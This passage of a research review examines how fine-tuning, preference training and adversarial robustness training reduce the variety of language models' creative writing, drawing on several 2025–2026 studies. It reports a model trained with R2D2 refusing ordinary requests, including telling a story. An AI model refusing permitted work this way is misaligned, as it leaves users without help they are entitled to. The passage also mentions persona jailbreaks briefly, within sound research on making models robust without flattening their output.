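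Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the openings of human stories and had them write the rest. The study used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that people wrote from prompts in workshops, and 100 from a public website. The researchers cut each story at four points and collected five continuations at each point. The table gives results for the *New Yorker* stories. The first row shows how unevenly a story moves between topics, since human writers tend to dwell on one subject and then jump to another.

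| Measure | Human | Base | Fine-tuning | Preferences | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variation between continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.37–0.43 |

The largest drop in the second row comes at fine-tuning, where variation falls from six times the human level to slightly below it, but the base model's range may reflect erratic writing more than useful variety. The third row is a closer measure of output diversity because it compares responses to the same prompt. In that row, fine-tuning removed only 17% of the variation, and preference training caused most of the remaining loss. The prompt format also changed between the base model and the fine-tuned one, which may explain part of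 the drop at that step. Reinforcement learning changed little on any of the three measures.

The final model also adapted less to the text it was continuing. Human stories from *The New Yorker* differ sharply in style from those on the public website, but the model's continuations of the two were almost indistinguishable.

The evidence on emotion is weaker. Li and colleagues counted how many sentences expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, or no strong feeling. They write that post-training overshot the human level and left each share further from it than in the base model, but their figures don't support this. Conflict fell from 47% of sentences to 7.5%, which is closer to the human level of about 20%. Surprise and curiosity also ended up closer, and neutral sentences were about as far off as before. In three other model families, post-training brought the combined share of conflict,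 surprise and curiosity down from 55–68% to 33–39%, near the human 41%. A more favourable interpretation, that post-training tones down overwrought prose as an editor would, may therefore still be possible, though Li and colleagues consider and reject it. They did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt. They compared three lines of post-training that start from the same base model. The Think line trains the model to reason, using examples written by two other models. The Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains it on examples from a wider range of sources. The third line skips the first two stages and uses only reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's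 diversity in meaning remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Fine-tuning | Preferences | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

The stage at which variety is lost therefore depends on the training data. Training on examples from two teachers immediately removed most of the variety, leaving little for preference training to remove. Further fine-tuning on broader data raised diversity from 38% to 62%, which suggests that the loss isn't permanent. Preference training then removed most of what the Instruct line had regained.

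In creative writing, the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the 16 stories written from one prompt are effectively different, fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The model line trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all its variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. These experiments used a lower sampling temperature (a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words) than the base model's developers recommend, which may have made the base model's stories less varied and worse than usual.

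In the Think model's stories, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between the stories' meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was telling more similar stories in more varied words, so judging variety by wording alone would have given the opposite result.

Some loss of diversity is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes has fewer different answers to give. To separate this kind of loss from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. By that measure, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on tasks with strict formatting instructions. The same calculation isn't possible for stories, which can't be sorted into correct and incorrect.

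Khoriaty and colleagues tested an earlier Olmo model with 7 billion parameters and found that diversity fell at every training stage, including the last. Overall, fine-tuning on narrow data and training on preferences seem to cause most of the loss, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks much less. But all three studies that measured individual stages used Olmo models, and with other developers' data the loss could occur at different stages.

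### Getting some of the variety back

Sahu and colleagues tried to restore variety by teaching a post-trained model to write partly like its base model. They generated responses to 4,000 writing prompts by switching between the two models within each response. The base model supplied words where many continuations were plausible, and the post-trained model supplied punctuation and the more predictable words. They put markers around the base model's passages, then fine-tuned the post-trained model on these responses. The fine-tuned model inserts the markers and no longer needs the base model.

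The table shows scores before and after this training. The first two columns measure output diversity. Coherence and relevance are scored from 1 to 5, and a reward model scores writing quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | Distance in meaning | Difference in plot | Coherence | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 → 0.458 | 0.366 → 0.545 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
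| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 → 0.395 | 0.442 → 0.523 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 → 0.295 | 0.416 → 0.483 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 → 0.369 | 0.453 → 0.498 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.253 → 0.301 | 0.466 → 0.478 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Plots became more varied for every model, though only barely for the largest Qwen3. In a small study, three annotators judged the trained Llama model's stories more creative than the original model's in 70% of comparisons. They judged them more diverse in 57%, which could be chance.

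Relevance to the prompt fell for all five models, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the abstract's claim that the method works "without sacrificing quality" is too generous. For Llama, the markers also account for little of the added variety. Training on the same texts without them raised the distance in meaning to 0.444, almost as high as with them, though the writing was worse.

The main results don't include the base models, so they can't show what share of the original loss of variety the method recovered. They also don't include safety tests. The method uses text from a base model, which has had no safety training, so a developer who used it on a robust model would need to check that the model still resisted attacks.

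### The missing comparison

No published study appears to measure creative variety in one model before and after adversarial training. In the position paper *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) says that how to make AI safe without making its output more uniform "remains understudied". *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* reports an adversarial training experiment that measures the variety of harmful behaviour its attacks produce, but not the variety of the trained model's ordinary writing.

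The closest experiment is by Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They took a fine-tuned Llama 7B and compared four ways of training it further, including DPO and reinforcement learning. The training data was roughly half ordinary instructions and half safety examples. Every method except ORPO made responses more alike in meaning. The differences were small when the researchers averaged this measure with two others.

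This shows that post-training with a lot of safety data can reduce variety, but it doesn't show that the safety data caused the reduction. Janiak and colleagues didn't train a version on the ordinary instructions alone, and preference training reduces variety even without safety data. Their safety examples also came from a fixed dataset rather than a search for the model's failures.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same ordinary data, add attacks to one copy's training, and then compare the variety of 16 stories per prompt from each copy across a few hundred prompts. Until someone does this, the main evidence comes from related experiments that test the ways robustness training might reduce variety.

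### Would training for consistent answers make stories more alike?

Some robustness training teaches a model to give the same response to every wording of a request. If the wording of a creative prompt affects how original the result is, this training could remove one of the user's main ways to get better ideas.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how much the prompt matters. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts and 100 responses from each model to each prompt. An automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5. They then split the score $Y$ of model $m$ on prompt $p$ in run $r$ into parts:

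$$Y_{mpr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_p+(\alpha\beta)_{mp}+\epsilon_{mpr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model, $\beta_p$ is the effect of the prompt, and $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is the interaction between them, since some prompts suit some models better than others. The last term is the variation between runs of the same prompt on the same model. The model explained 41% of the variance in originality, the prompt 36%, their interaction 12%, and variation between runs 11%.

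Most of the 36% comes from prompts that give different instructions. Originality rose when the prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, encouraged it to think across subjects, or asked it to avoid generic ideas. Ordinary paraphrases, spelling mistakes and changes in the order of information made little difference. Consistency training that taught a model to ignore only these small changes could preserve nearly all its response to the prompts that helped.

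A small, unrelated rule about format did reduce variety. When the prompt banned titles and colons, the models fell back on the same phrasings, and the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points, though originality didn't fall.

The risk is greater when robustness training covers personas. Assigning a model a persona was one of the best ways to get original ideas, but it is also a common jailbreak tactic. A model that learned to disregard every assigned persona would be harder to attack and probably less inventive. Adding harmless persona requests to the training data could prevent this loss of inventiveness, as adding harmless fiction requests can for fiction.

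The 12 models include GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 may have been the first model that OpenAI trained with automated attackers. Both averaged more than 150 ideas per response. This is only mildly reassuring, because a long list can still be repetitive and the two models differ in other ways.

### Would it concentrate probability on fewer responses?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, which can lower entropy. Developers often limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model has

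$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Mohammadi uses the example of two names for a new product that are equally likely at first and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.4. With $\beta=1$, the better name would get 65% of the probability. With $\beta=0.1$, it would get 99.8%, and the other name would almost disappear even though it was only somewhat worse.

The formula also gives a reason to expect robustness training to reduce variety less than preference training does. Under the formula, two responses that earn the same reward keep the same relative probabilities. Two different safe stories would earn the same reward if it depended only on whether the model resisted an attack and completed its task, whereas a reward based on people's preferences would always be higher for the more pleasant story.

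Real training doesn't always reach this ideal. Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the Instruct line removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics, even though the reward checked only whether the answer was right. Olmo's recipe has no penalty for moving away from the original model, so training didn't push the model back towards its other ways of solving the problems. But pass-or-fail rewards often don't narrow a model's output, and the line trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of its diversity on average.

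Methods that train on a fixed refusal, such as R2D2, are designed to concentrate probability on that refusal. This is harmless if it affects only dangerous requests. When it spreads to ordinary requests, the model loses variety and also fails to do what was asked, as when the model trained with R2D2 refused to tell a story.

### Could narrow training spoil unrelated writing?

Fine-tuning on one kind of data can affect unrelated tasks. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example with Llama 3.2 1B. Jo fine-tuned the model to match the range of short answers people gave to questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. Jo then gave the fine-tuned model eight unrelated requests and compared 100 responses to each with the original model's.

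After training, the model left about a third of its stories unfinished. It also wrote more often about a girl in a village. Its jokes usually had a set-up but no punchline, though they were more varied than those of the original model, which mostly told one type.

The damage seems to come mainly from how short the training answers were. The model had learned to stop after a few words, and Jo found that its responses to other requests had become shorter too. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice political opinions had no visible effect on stories or jokes. So narrow data doesn't always harm creative writing, but a model trained on answers with one fixed form can carry that form over to other tasks.

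Attack data often has this form, because the right response to a jailbreak is usually a short refusal. A model trained on little else might learn to be brief as well as cautious. This might not show up in exam scores. The *Family Feud* model, for example, did better than the original on a general knowledge test, even though it could no longer finish its stories reliably. But Jo's model is tiny by current standards, and he trained it without any ordinary conversations to preserve its other abilities. He also judged the stories and jokes himself, without a systematic score.

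### How much ordinary data and task rewards can protect

Developers usually mix attacks with a much larger amount of ordinary data. To test how little safety data a model needs, *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 instructions in the style of lists or poems and only 50 safety examples. When the safety examples matched the style of the other data, the model stayed as safe as before and still learned the new style. Adding more safety examples made attacks succeed less often, but the model's responses to ordinary instructions got worse.

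A small amount of safety data may therefore be enough to keep a model safe without much effect on its writing. But the experiment started from a model that already had safety training and measured the quality of its responses rather than their variety. Making a model resist an attacker who keeps searching may take far more data. The share of attacks in the data also doesn't indicate how strongly they affect the model, as R2D2's early collapse into refusing everything showed.

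The effect of robustness training also depends on how much variety is left when it starts. In the Think line, preference training reduced variety by only four points because fine-tuning had already removed most of it. Robustness training that follows ordinary post-training may also have little left to remove, so the additional loss may be small even if the finished model's stories vary little.

Rewarding the defender for completing its task may preserve the quality of each response, but it doesn't preserve diversity across responses, because the reward scores each response separately. In the example of the ten stories about a clockmaker, every story would receive the full reward.

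The additional loss of variety is probably small for a large model that trains mainly against prompt injections, with plenty of ordinary data and a reward for finishing its tasks. It is likely to be larger for a small model fine-tuned mostly on refusals, especially if fiction and personas appear only in the attacks. Both estimates rest on indirect evidence. A developer who cares about creative writing would have to measure variety and probably reward it.
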